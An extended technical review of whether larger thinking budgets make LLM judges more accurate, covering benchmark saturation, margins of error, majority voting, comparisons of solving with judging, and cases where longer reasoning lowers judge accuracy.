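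The researchers attribute most of the judges' failures to missing evidence. They examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges got wrong. In about 61% of them, the search had not found the passage that would have settled the question, and in another 15% the sampled frames did not include the decisive moment. Thinking longer can't supply the missing passage or frames. Faulty reasoning accounted for about 16% of the errors.

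This explanation fits the strongest judges better than it fits Flash-Lite, where the model itself seems to be a large part of the problem. When the search covered only the two video segments containing the answer, Flash-Lite's accuracy rose to just 63.9%. It also reversed its verdict on roughly half of the pairs when the two answers swapped places.

On one proof-grading benchmark, more thinking improved one judge but not another. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges an olympiad problem, a correct solution and a candidate proof, and compared their pass-or-fail decisions with those of human experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 84.0% of 200 proofs at its default setting, using about 2,400 thinking tokens per proof. At high effort it used about 10,400 tokens per proof and cost four times as much, but agreement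 was still 84.0%. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting.

Gemini's lower setting already allowed substantial thinking, while GPT-OSS-120B began with almost none, so both results would fit a single curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The models also graded different samples of 200 proofs. The pass rates Grayzel reports for the rest of the benchmark imply that a judge that marked every proof as failing would have agreed with the humans on 68.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's sample. With minimal thinking, GPT-OSS-120B did only slightly better.

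The broadest test to find almost no change in accuracy with a larger budget is in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026). Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, marked 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. Moving from low to medium effort changed their accuracy by an average of 0.1 points. But the judges could see the correct answer and averaged 96.5%, so they had little room to improve.

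The way the items were labeled weakens the result further. The researchers ran 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort on 600 items. When at least 90% of the combinations agreed on an item, as they did on 553, the researchers treated that verdict as correct. All 60 agreed on 429 items, so no judge could be wrong on those at either effort level. If more thinking had corrected a mistake that nearly all the other combinations made, the correction would have counted as an error. The researchers labeled the other 47 items by hand. On these, 13.5% of verdicts differed between low and medium effort, but accuracy changed by only 0.3 points because improvements and new mistakes nearly cancelled out.

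More effort can also help a model judge one task and hurt it on another. The two gpt-oss models that gained so much on olympiad proofs became slightly less accurate with more effort in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025), where they scored how well software tests covered what they were meant to check.

### Has the judge reached its limit, or has the test?

A judge's curve can look flat because the test is too small to show a gain. JudgeBench has 350 pairs. For a judge that gets 80% right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 350), or 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 4.2 points. At 93% accuracy the margin is 2.7 points. For the 42 coding pairs alone, at 80% accuracy, it is about 12 points. Showing each pair in both orders doesn't narrow the margin much, because the two verdicts concern the same question.

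Comparing two budgets on the same pairs is more precise, since most verdicts stay the same and only those that change affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose a larger budget changes 35 of the 350 verdicts, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The margin of error for the difference is then about √35 / 350 × 1.96, or 3.3 points, so a real gain of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. With the same rate of changes, reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 960 pairs, and the 1,763 items of RewardBench 2 outside the Ties domain would give a margin of about 1.5 points.

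Gemini's flat result in proof grading is consistent with either a small gain or a small loss from quadrupling its thinking. Ten of its 200 decisions changed between the two settings, five in each direction, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 200 proofs cover only 30 problems.

A judge's results also vary by chance from run to run. When Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B four times on the same 200 proofs at the same effort, its agreement with the humans ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%. With only one run per effort level, a difference of several points between levels could be due to chance.

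Even with enough items, a test can't show improvement beyond its ceiling. This is now a serious problem for JudgeBench. Subramanian measured 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, slightly above GPT-5.6 with thinking on, and cites another study's score of 93.1% for GPT-6. Opus 5.5 was wrong on about 19 of the 350 pairs. If 5% of the labels were mistaken, a judge that was always right would score 95%, so Opus 5.5 would have almost nothing left to gain. On the RewardBench 2 sample, Opus 5.5 scored 88.5%. That leaves more room, but language models settled the factuality labels, so the true ceiling is probably below 100%. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes RewardBench 2 as approaching saturation for judging whether answers follow instructions.

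No published study appears to have run a late-2026 model on JudgeBench or RewardBench 2 at three or more effort levels. Subramanian ran GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 no higher than medium effort. A sweep from medium effort upwards on JudgeBench would now reveal little about the best models, but it could reveal more about small ones. Qwen3.5-4B had a limit of about 4,000 thinking tokens, and the software had to force between 26% and 63% of its verdicts because the model hadn't finished thinking. Its accuracy might well rise with a larger budget.

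A coarse scoring scale can also limit how much a judge gains from more thinking. Grayzel's judges could give a proof only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, while the human experts also used the grades in between, and a proof needed at least 6 to pass. A judge that considered a proof worth 4 or 5 points had to choose between 1 and 6. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, a panel of three judges unanimously passed 45 that the humans had failed, and 32 of those had a human grade of 4 or 5. Even if more thinking led a judge to agree with the human grader about such a proof, the judge might still give it a 6 and wrongly pass it.

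Some of the human grades may also be debatable. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 proofs where the panel and the humans disagreed, without showing it either side's grades. It sided with the humans on 22 and with the panel on 18. This suggests that many of the disputes weren't obvious mistakes by the judges, though it doesn't prove that the human grades were wrong.

A flat curve is better evidence that a judge has reached its own limit when other judges score well above it on the same items. In proof grading, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 88.1% over four runs on the 200 proofs where Gemini stayed at 84.0%. On the video test, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 75.4%, compared with Flash-Lite's 59.7%, and human annotators agreed with the intended answer on 93.0% of a sample. Neither flat curve had reached its test's ceiling, though the ten judges marking answers to Humanity's Last Exam probably had reached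 theirs.

### One long thought or several short verdicts?

A developer can also spend a larger budget on parallel scaling, by taking the majority of several separate verdicts. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of being right on every item and its verdicts are independent. A majority of five is right when at least three of the verdicts are right, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

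If a judge has a 60% chance of being right on each item and its verdicts are independent, taking the majority of five verdicts raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. But if the judge always gets the same 60% of items right and the same 40% wrong, all five verdicts agree and accuracy stays at 60%.

Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose the judge has a 90% chance of being right on half the items and a 30% chance on the other half, which again averages 60%. A majority of five is right on 99% of the easier items but only 16% of the harder ones, so overall accuracy falls to 58%. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches 50%, the share of items on which the judge is right more often than not. Longer thinking doesn't have this limit, because it can change the judge's chance of being right on each item.

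Pandit and colleagues tested whether many low-effort verdicts could replace one high-effort verdict. They had gpt-oss-20b judge each solution 32 times at low effort, drew random sets of 4 to 16 of these attempts, and took the majority verdict on each step. Balanced F1 barely changed from its low-effort level of 59.7%, far below the 70.9% the model reached at high effort.

Their explanation is that a proof has to be checked in order, so more time on each step helps more than several hurried readings. The judges' leniency may matter too, since weaker judges in the study tended to accept nearly every step. If a judge misses the same mistake in most of its attempts, the majority vote will also miss it.

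Grayzel's repeated runs support this second explanation. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B passed more proofs than the human graders did, and both gained more from a strict voting rule than from a majority vote. The table shows each model's agreement with the human graders when its three runs on up to 200 proofs are combined. The single-run averages are calculated from the reported results.

| Judge | Average of single runs | Majority of three | Pass only if all three pass |
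|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 84.7% | 88.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.5% | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.8% | 90.1% | 89.5% |

Majority voting added about a point or less. Requiring three passes added 4.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 3.4 for Gemma, because it removed proofs that the judge passed only some of the time. DeepSeek, which tended to grade too harshly, did slightly better with a majority. Combining several verdicts can therefore help a judge that is too lenient or too harsh, if the rule for combining them offsets that bias. Choosing that rule requires some items with known answers. Pandit and colleagues used a majority, so a stricter rule might have worked better.

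Wen and colleagues found larger gains from majority voting. Their benchmark contains 842 instructions, each with about seven answers for a judge to rank by how well they follow it. In the checklist task, the judge decides whether each answer meets each requirement, and answers that meet more requirements rank higher. In the pairwise task, the judge compares the answers two at a time. The score is Kendall correlation, which is 1 if the judge's ranking matches the human one, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Human annotators scored 0.755 on the checklist task.

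| Setting | Qwen3-32B, checklist | Qwen3-32B, pairwise | GLM-4.6, checklist | GLM-4.6, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 0.253 | 0.106 | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| Thinking on | 0.285 | 0.129 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Majority of 3 | 0.298 | 0.147 | 0.460 | 0.297 |
| Majority of 5 | 0.296 | 0.165 | 0.484 | 0.302 |
| Majority of 7 | 0.298 | 0.163 | 0.484 | 0.304 |
| Majority of 9 | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.480 | 0.293 |

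The gains from voting are in addition to those from thinking, because the baseline for voting is the judge with thinking on. For GLM-4.6 on the checklist task, thinking added 0.138 and voting added up to 0.062 more. On the pairwise task, voting added up to 0.034, twice as much as thinking. Wen and colleagues report that the benefit levels off beyond seven verdicts. Most of it came within the first five, and in one case within the first three.

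Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing from voting on the checklist task. It was also much worse than GLM-4.6 at noticing broken requirements. If it overlooks the same ones every time, more votes won't help, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

The largest gain from parallel scaling comes from judges that score answers with thinking off. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 rate each of the four answers in RewardBench 2 items from 1 to 10. It gave the right answer the highest score on 71.7% of items with one rating per answer and on 81.5% with the average of eight, and most of the improvement came from the first three ratings. Smaller models gained more, with GPT-5.4 mini improving by 14.4 points and GPT-5.4 nano by 19.1. For the full model, eight ratings cost only about five times as much as one, because the provider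 charged once for reading the prompt.

Much of this improvement may come from breaking ties. The researchers counted every tie for first place as wrong. GPT-5.4 produced ties on 20.4% of items with one rating but on only 4.5% with the average of eight, since averages are rarely equal. If every tie had been between the right answer and one wrong answer, and had been broken at random, the single ratings would have scored about 82% and the averages about 84%, a gain of only 2 points. Some ties must have been between wrong answers or among more than two answers, so the gain from better judgement is probably between 2 and 10 points.

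Lail and Markham didn't test higher effort, so their results can't show whether spending the tokens on one long thought would have worked better. Strong judges that think may have less to gain from voting, because their verdicts are already consistent. In Subramanian's tests with thinking off, GPT-5.6 changed its verdict on 9.7% of JudgeBench pairs when the answers swapped places, while the judges with thinking on changed theirs on only 1.4% to 2.6%. If the judges that think are as consistent when asked the same question repeatedly, a vote will almost always match their first verdict.

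## Do the same models gain more when they solve?

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b as solvers at low, medium and high effort. Pandit and colleagues tested the same two models as judges of the steps in olympiad proofs, so we can compare solving and judging with the same model at the same effort setting. The table shows accuracy for solving without tools such as a programming environment, and balanced F1 for judging. "Gap closed" is the share of the distance to a perfect score that high effort removed. On the solving tests, this is the share of errors removed.

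| Test | gpt-oss-20b, low → high | Gap closed | gpt-oss-120b, low → high | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving: AIME 2025 | 37.1% → 91.7% | 87% | 50.4% → 92.5% | 85% |
| Solving: GPQA Diamond | 56.8% → 71.5% | 34% | 67.1% → 80.1% | 40% |
| Solving: MMLU | 80.4% → 85.3% | 25% | 85.9% → 90.0% | 29% |
| Solving: Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2% → 10.9% | 7% | 5.2% → 14.9% | 10% |
| Judging: steps of olympiad proofs | 59.7% → 70.9% | 28% | 61.5% → 74.6% | 34% |

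AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU has exam questions in many subjects. Both are multiple choice with four options.

Whether the models gain more when they solve depends on the test. On AIME, high effort added 42 to 55 points, compared with 11 to 13 for judging. On GPQA Diamond it added 13 to 15 points, about the same as for judging, and on the other two solving tests it added less than 10. The AIME gain was smaller when gpt-oss-120b could use tools. High effort then raised its score by 25 points, from 72.9% to 97.9%, compared with 42 points without tools.

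### Putting the gains on one scale

Guessing scores almost nothing on AIME, so correcting for chance leaves the solving gains there at 0.55 for the 20b model and 0.42 for the 120b model. Guessing scores 25% on GPQA Diamond, so the corrected gains there are 0.20 and 0.17.

Balanced F1 is harder to correct for guessing because different ways of guessing get different scores. The ordinary average of the two rates, for accepting right steps and rejecting wrong ones, works better because any judge that ignores the content of the steps scores 50%. At high effort, this average was 75.2% for the 20b model and 78.1% for the 120b model.

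The averages at low effort aren't published, but the balanced F1 scores give a range for them. For gpt-oss-120b, the average was at least 61.5%, because balanced F1 is a harmonic mean and can't exceed the ordinary mean, and at most 72.2%, as calculated earlier. High effort added between 5.9 and 16.6 points, or 0.12 to 0.33 after correction for chance. For gpt-oss-20b, the corrected gain was between 0.08 and 0.31. If each model accepted right steps as often at low effort as at high effort, the corrected gains were about 0.16 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.13 for gpt-oss-20b, slightly below those on GPQA Diamond.

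The largest judging gains possible given these scores are smaller than the solvers' gains on AIME 2025 and their gains of 0.50 and 0.40 on AIME 2024. But the solvers' gains on GPQA fall within the range of possible judging gains, so we can't tell from the scores which were larger.

Grayzel's proof-grading results for gpt-oss-120b suggest that a judge can gain more than this. The model's agreement with human graders rose by 12 points, from 72% at minimal effort. A judge that gave every proof a failing grade would agree 68.5% of the time. With that as the chance level, the gain is 12 / 31.5 = 0.38, close to the 0.42 on AIME 2025. With a coin flip as the chance level, it is 0.24. But this judge was shown a correct solution, and the range of effort was wider. OpenAI trained the model on only three effort levels, so the hosting service presumably had to convert "minimal" and "xhigh" into settings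 the model supported.

### What else differs between the tasks

The same effort level can produce very different amounts of thinking on different tasks. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b used over 20,000 tokens per AIME problem. Pandit and colleagues report judging scores by effort level, not by tokens used. If, for example, high effort added 15,000 tokens per AIME problem but only 3,000 per proof judged, the solver's gain of 0.55 would be 0.037 per thousand tokens, and a judging gain of 0.13 would be 0.043 per thousand. The judge would gain more per token, although its total gain was much smaller.

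The problems also differ in difficulty. Of the 72 olympiad solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 that the judges marked, only four were fully correct. If gpt-oss had tried to write those proofs itself, it might have failed most of them at every effort level, as it did with the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It could then have gained less as a solver than as a judge.

Scoring also differs. An AIME answer is right or wrong as a whole, while a proof in the judging test has about nine steps, each with its own verdict. Because mistakes carry forward to later steps, noticing one early mistake can change several verdicts. The prompt also asked the judge to write out its reasoning about every step in its visible reply, so the judge still did some reasoning at low effort.

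Truncation can distort both scores. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) uses a judge to check the reasoning behind a solver's answers, and an unfinished verdict can't count towards approval. The paper also recalculates the scores with every unfinished verdict counted as an approval. The resulting change in the scores is the largest effect the judge's limit could have had. A similar check on the gpt-oss results would show how much of the gain at high effort unfinished answers hide.

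A rougher comparison for Qwen3-1.7B shows no clear advantage for solving. In the *ThinkBit* study, the model gained 0.16 on competition mathematics when its thinking limit rose from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. As a judge in Zhang and colleagues' tests, it gained 0.17 after correction for chance when thinking was switched on, using 19 times as many tokens. But the solver had a better starting point, because it could already use up to 1,000 thinking tokens while the judge had none, and only some of the judging items involved mathematics. The extra thinking also removed 61% of the solver's errors but only 28% of the judge's.

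### How many tokens does each job use?

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how much one model writes when solving and when judging. They trained a model based on Llama-3.1-8B to solve a problem and then write a short critique of its own solution, ending in a verdict of correct or incorrect. The model learned to write critiques by imitating gpt-oss-120b. Further training rewarded it when its verdict agreed with an automatic check of the answer.

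On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the median solution took 815 tokens and the median critique took 84, a ratio of 9.7. On the harder OlympiadBench, solutions were more than twice as long but critiques did not get longer, so the ratio rose to 28.6. Eight critiques of a MATH500 solution would use fewer output tokens than one more solution, though the model would also have to read the solution for each critique.

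These short critiques helped the model pick better answers. When it attempted each MATH500 problem eight times, an average attempt was right 52.3% of the time, and the attempt it rated highest was right 60.9% of the time. On OlympiadBench, the figures were 20.2% and 26.0%. A majority vote over the eight answers, which requires no judging, did slightly better than the highest-rated attempt on both tests.

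The ratio compares how much this model wrote for each job, which matters for cost. It doesn't show how much the tokens improved accuracy, because the researchers didn't compare the same problems at different budgets. The model wrote much longer solutions on OlympiadBench than on MATH500 but solved far fewer problems. The solutions were longer because the problems were harder, and some of the extra text may have been wasted.

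A short critique may also mean that the judge stopped too soon. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the judge accepted 95.5% of correct solutions but caught only 45.3% of wrong ones. In one MATH500 example, it repeated the solver's calculation of a polynomial remainder, got the same wrong value and accepted it. In another, it substituted the proposed answer back into the equation and found the error. More tokens might have let it try a second kind of check after the solution passed the first, but the study didn't test this.

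The length of a critique also depends on training. This model learned from another model's critiques, and the final stage of training capped its own at 1,024 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro used thousands of thinking tokens to judge each proof in Grayzel's tests, so judging does not always take few tokens.

### Solvers level off too

Comparing a solver whose score is still rising steeply with thinking length to a judge whose score has levelled off would be unfair. OpenAI describes its models' returns on most tasks as log-linear, meaning that multiplying the thinking length by a given factor adds about the same number of points each time. Each extra thousand tokens therefore adds fewer points than the last. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-20b gained 35.0 points between low and medium effort and 19.6 between medium and high.

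More reasoning effort doesn't reliably help the gpt-oss models even when they are answering questions themselves. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, gpt-oss-20b scored 9.0% at low effort, 12.9% at medium and 10.8% at high. On another set, whose grading criteria several physicians had validated, both gpt-oss models scored slightly lower at high effort than at low.

Forcing a solver to keep thinking can do much more harm. *Does Thinking More always Help?* tested three small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, on three sets of mathematics problems. For one model on one set, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other combinations of model and problem set. The extra thinking came from inserting "Wait" when a model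 was ready to answer, so a model that chose to think for longer might not get worse.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection...* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) reports an even earlier plateau. It tests the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family on 200 problems from each of three sets. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the model was about as accurate with 256 thinking tokens as when the only limit was 10,000 tokens for the whole output.

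The model may have needed more than 256 tokens. For MATH-500, the 95% confidence interval for the smallest sufficient budget ran from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the whole range tested. The software closed the thinking section at the limit but let the model continue writing, so it could finish its working in the visible answer. Without the thinking limit, the model scored 62.5% on MATH-500, barely above its 59.5% on the much harder AIME problems, which suggests that the automatic grading may have missed some right answers. Qwen3-1.7B's gain also shows that some solvers benefit from thousands of tokens on competition problems.

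On AIME, the model's accuracy depended almost entirely on whether it finished thinking. It finished on 56.5% of the problems, using about 4,100 tokens on average, and got 96.5% of those right. It was still thinking at 10,000 tokens on the other 43.5% and got only 11.5% of those right. Oladri and colleagues found the same split on the 30 AIME problems from 2025, which appeared after the model's training. The model finished 11 and got all of them right, but got none of the other 19 right. A higher token limit would help only if the model was making progress on some of the unfinished problems instead of repeating itself.

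In more recent models, extra effort can make a solver more reliable even on problems it can already solve. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are simple for people, such as counting mugs in a picture, in 136 families of four similar questions. The researchers estimated how often a model would be right at least once in 16 attempts at a family, four per question, and how often it would be right all 16 times.

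At both low and high effort, models were right at least once on nearly every family. From low to high effort, the share of families on which they were right in all 16 attempts rose from 63.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and from 35.3% to 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These gains look larger than they would if measured by ordinary accuracy. If attempts were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right 61% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy would do so 85% of the time.

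The models differed in how soon their gains levelled off. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the share of families with a perfect record rose from 8.0% with no thinking to 44.7% at high effort, and 78% of that rise came by low effort. Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting, but GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored 18 to 20 points lower at low effort.

The benefit of more thinking also depended on the type of question. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low, its score fell 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3.1 on tasks that depended on seeing an image correctly. The judge of long videos described earlier also gained almost nothing above low effort. More thinking seems to do little for a model that has missed the relevant detail, whether it is judging or solving.

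### Solving and judging the same questions

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) comes closest to a budget sweep among the studies that test solving and judging on the same questions. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, with 190 facts per year. For each fact, a model had to supply the answer, judge a true statement and judge a false one. False closing prices, for example, were off by up to 2%. They ran every model at low and medium effort.

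Medium effort changed accuracy at supplying facts by no more than one point in any model. It raised judging accuracy, averaged over true and false statements, from 73% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 63% to 67% for GPT-5.4 mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash gained one and two points, which could be chance, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost four. So the gains were in judging rather than in supplying facts, the reverse of the result on AIME.

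Much of GPT-5.4 mini's improvement came from accepting more statements, whether true or false. From low to medium effort, the share of true statements it accepted rose from 71% to 91%, but the share of false ones it rejected fell from 54% to 43%. If 90% of the statements had been true, its accuracy would have risen from 69% to 86%. If 90% had been false, its accuracy would have fallen from 56% to 48%, so a user who mostly checks doubtful claims would have been worse off with more thinking.

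This experiment is also narrow, because recalling an old lottery number is very different from working out an answer. Davidson and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort isn't a useful way to make models better at supplying facts. In a comparable experiment on mathematics, the solver could easily gain more than the judge.

Other studies cover both solving and judging but don't compare how much each gains from a larger budget. *S2J* (2025) measures both on the same problems, but it compares models rather than budgets. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) matches budgets on mathematics problems and reports that a longer first attempt uses compute more efficiently than having the same model verify its answer afterwards. However, it scores the final answers, so it doesn't measure how much the verdicts improve.

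Pandit and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own proofs. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which the researchers take as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than solving. But this result is easy to achieve, because the two shares would be equal if a judge accepted every step, and it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones to do better. The researchers also tested only one effort level, so their results can't show whether judging or solving gains more from thinking.

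### How strong is the comparison?

The table gives chance-corrected gains, calculated from the published scores. Only the last five rows use the same questions for both jobs.

| Model | Change in budget | Gain in solving | Gain in judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Low to high effort | 0.55 on AIME 2025; 0.20 on GPQA Diamond | 0.08 to 0.31 on steps of proofs |
| gpt-oss-120b | Low to high effort | 0.42 on AIME 2025; 0.17 on GPQA Diamond | 0.12 to 0.33 on steps of proofs |
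| Qwen3-1.7B | Solver: 1,000 to 16,000 tokens; judge: thinking off to on | 0.16 on competition mathematics | 0.17 on three judge benchmarks |
| GPT-5.4 | Low to medium effort | 0.00 on facts | 0.04 on facts |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Low to medium effort | 0.01 on facts | 0.08 on facts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low to medium effort | −0.01 on facts | 0.02 on facts |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low to medium effort | 0.00 on facts | 0.04 on facts |
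| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Low to medium effort | 0.00 on facts | −0.08 on facts |

The gpt-oss results are good evidence that more effort can help a model much more with solving short-answer competition mathematics than with checking olympiad proofs. They are weak evidence that solving gains more than judging in general, because the advantage disappears or becomes uncertain on science questions and reverses slightly on factual recall. None of these comparisons uses the same reasoning problems for both tasks and also reports token counts for both, so they don't show which task gains more per token. A direct test would have gpt-oss write proofs for the same 80 olympiad problems at each effort level, with experts marking them as strictly as they marked the proofs it judged.

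## When does longer thinking make a judge less accurate?

Most of the judges described so far became more accurate or levelled off with a larger thinking budget, but a few became less accurate. A judge's score may fall because the extra thinking led to worse verdicts, but it may also fall because the judge expressed the same assessment less precisely or ran out of tokens before giving a verdict.

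### Ten tokens against 8,192

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) is the largest test to find that longer thinking can make judges less accurate. It tested 16 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges of solutions that two other models had written to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge received the question, the correct answer and a solution, and had to say whether the solution's final answer was correct. In one setting, the judge had 10 tokens and replied with a single word. In the other, it had 8,192 tokens and explained its reasoning before answering. Each judge made 64,824 judgments per setting.

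Three of the models always think and would have used up the 10 tokens before reaching a verdict, so only 13 were tested in both settings. The table shows unweighted averages of the published accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K, GSM-Plus and MATH) and three general ones (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA).

| Judge | Mathematics, 10 → 8,192 tokens | General reasoning, 10 → 8,192 tokens |
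|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% → 67.0% | 47.2% → 63.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6% → 88.3% | 79.6% → 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% → 92.0% | 83.4% → 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.3% → 89.2% | 62.1% → 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.5% → 86.0% | 58.6% → 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9% → 94.4% | 58.7% → 80.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6% → 86.7% | 62.6% → 70.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3% → 91.9% | 80.9% → 83.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6% → 94.1% | 74.8% → 86.5% |
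| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% → 93.6% | 86.4% → 86.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4% → 93.8% | 85.8% → 86.8% |
| Phi-4 | 95.9% → 93.3% | 86.5% → 85.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 95.6% → 95.1% | 83.4% → 82.7% |

Compared with quick verdicts, reasoning made 8 of the 13 judges less accurate on mathematics but made 8 of the 13 more accurate on general tasks. The eight that lost accuracy on mathematics had all scored above 94% with 10 tokens, so they had little room to improve, and seven of them lost less than 3 percentage points. The five that gained had all scored below 90% with 10 tokens.

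Qwen2.5-3B lost the most accuracy, falling from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, and from 91.3% to 79.5% on MATH. For Phi-4 and the three largest Qwen3 models, most of the loss on mathematics came from GSM-Plus. Phi-4, for example, lost 6.7 points on GSM-Plus, 0.9 on GSM8K and 0.2 on MATH. One possible reason is that some of the supplied answers in GSM-Plus are wrong. A judge that reworked the problem might disagree with the supplied answer and be marked wrong even though it was right. Laddha and colleagues don't report checking for this.

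Qwen3-4B's accuracy on WinoGrande rose from 71.4% with 10 tokens to 94.6% with a larger budget, one of the largest gains on a general benchmark. WinoGrande asks which of two nouns a sentence refers to, but the judge already had the correct answer and only needed to compare it with the student's. Qwen3-4B's low score with 10 tokens looks more like trouble making that comparison in one word than trouble understanding the sentences. It scored slightly below the roughly 73% that a judge would get by accepting every solution, while Qwen3-8B scored 93.8% with the same 10 tokens. Laddha and colleagues instead attribute the gain to the step-by-step reasoning that WinoGrande questions require.

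The two settings differed in prompt as well as length, since only one asked for an explanation. For the Qwen3 models, the larger budget also switched thinking on and added randomness to the choice of each token. Qwen2.5-3B has no thinking mode, so its loss of accuracy came from writing a visible explanation. With only two budgets, the study can't show whether accuracy fell steadily with length or whether a few hundred tokens would have worked better than either budget.

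### Following the student's mistakes

Laddha and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-3B's additional errors on mathematics were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. They attribute this to "reasoning sycophancy", in which the judge works through the student's steps, finds them plausible and accepts the answer. Both prompts told the judge to ignore the student's steps, so a judge that worked through them was also not following its instructions. Laddha and colleagues don't give a count of such cases or test the explanation, for instance by hiding the steps.

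Other experiments make it plausible that a solution's steps can mislead a weak judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judges either an answer alone or an answer with the reasoning that produced it. On one set of factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of all the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 58.2% to 33.2%. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the reasoning, it accepted fewer answers and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

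On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning. This doesn't necessarily mean it judged better, because 94% of the answers were right and it was now accepting 99% of them. Tu and colleagues changed what the judge read, not how long it thought, so their results support only part of the explanation.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* found a related weakness in judges that had thinking on and a standard limit of 16,384 tokens. The researchers introduced errors into 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems. When they changed only the final answer, the open-weight judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted 34% of the solutions. When they also changed that value wherever it appeared in the steps, so that the steps agreed with the wrong answer, it accepted 54%. DeepSeek V4-Flash's acceptance rate rose from 18% to 25%, but a smaller judge's fell from 71%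 to 62%. One wrong number in the middle of a solution whose final answer was still right had no measurable effect on any of the three judges. A large thinking budget evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge checks each step.

Debates between judges can also lower accuracy. Laddha and colleagues had three copies of Qwen3-4B give verdicts, read each other's reasoning and revise their verdicts over up to five rounds. The debate scored 87.0%, slightly below the 87.8% that one copy scored alone with the same token limit. When the copies initially disagreed, incorrect arguments from the others changed a correct copy's verdict in 35–40% of cases.

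The losses on mathematics are a special case because the judge is given the correct answer. It only has to check whether two answers match, and a long explanation gives it more chances to get distracted. Qwen3-4B lost 2.6 points on mathematics in *SLMJURY*, but it gained 19 points on mathematics and code when Jayarao and colleagues switched thinking on without showing it the answer. The *SLMJURY* results are a good reason to try quick verdicts when a reference answer is available, but they provide little evidence about judging without one.

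### From a graded opinion to a single score

Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software normally records only the score the judge writes, which is usually the most likely one. Averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, also captures how strongly the judge leans towards a higher or lower score. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows mathematically that recording only the most likely score loses information, because many different sets of probabilities have the same most likely score.

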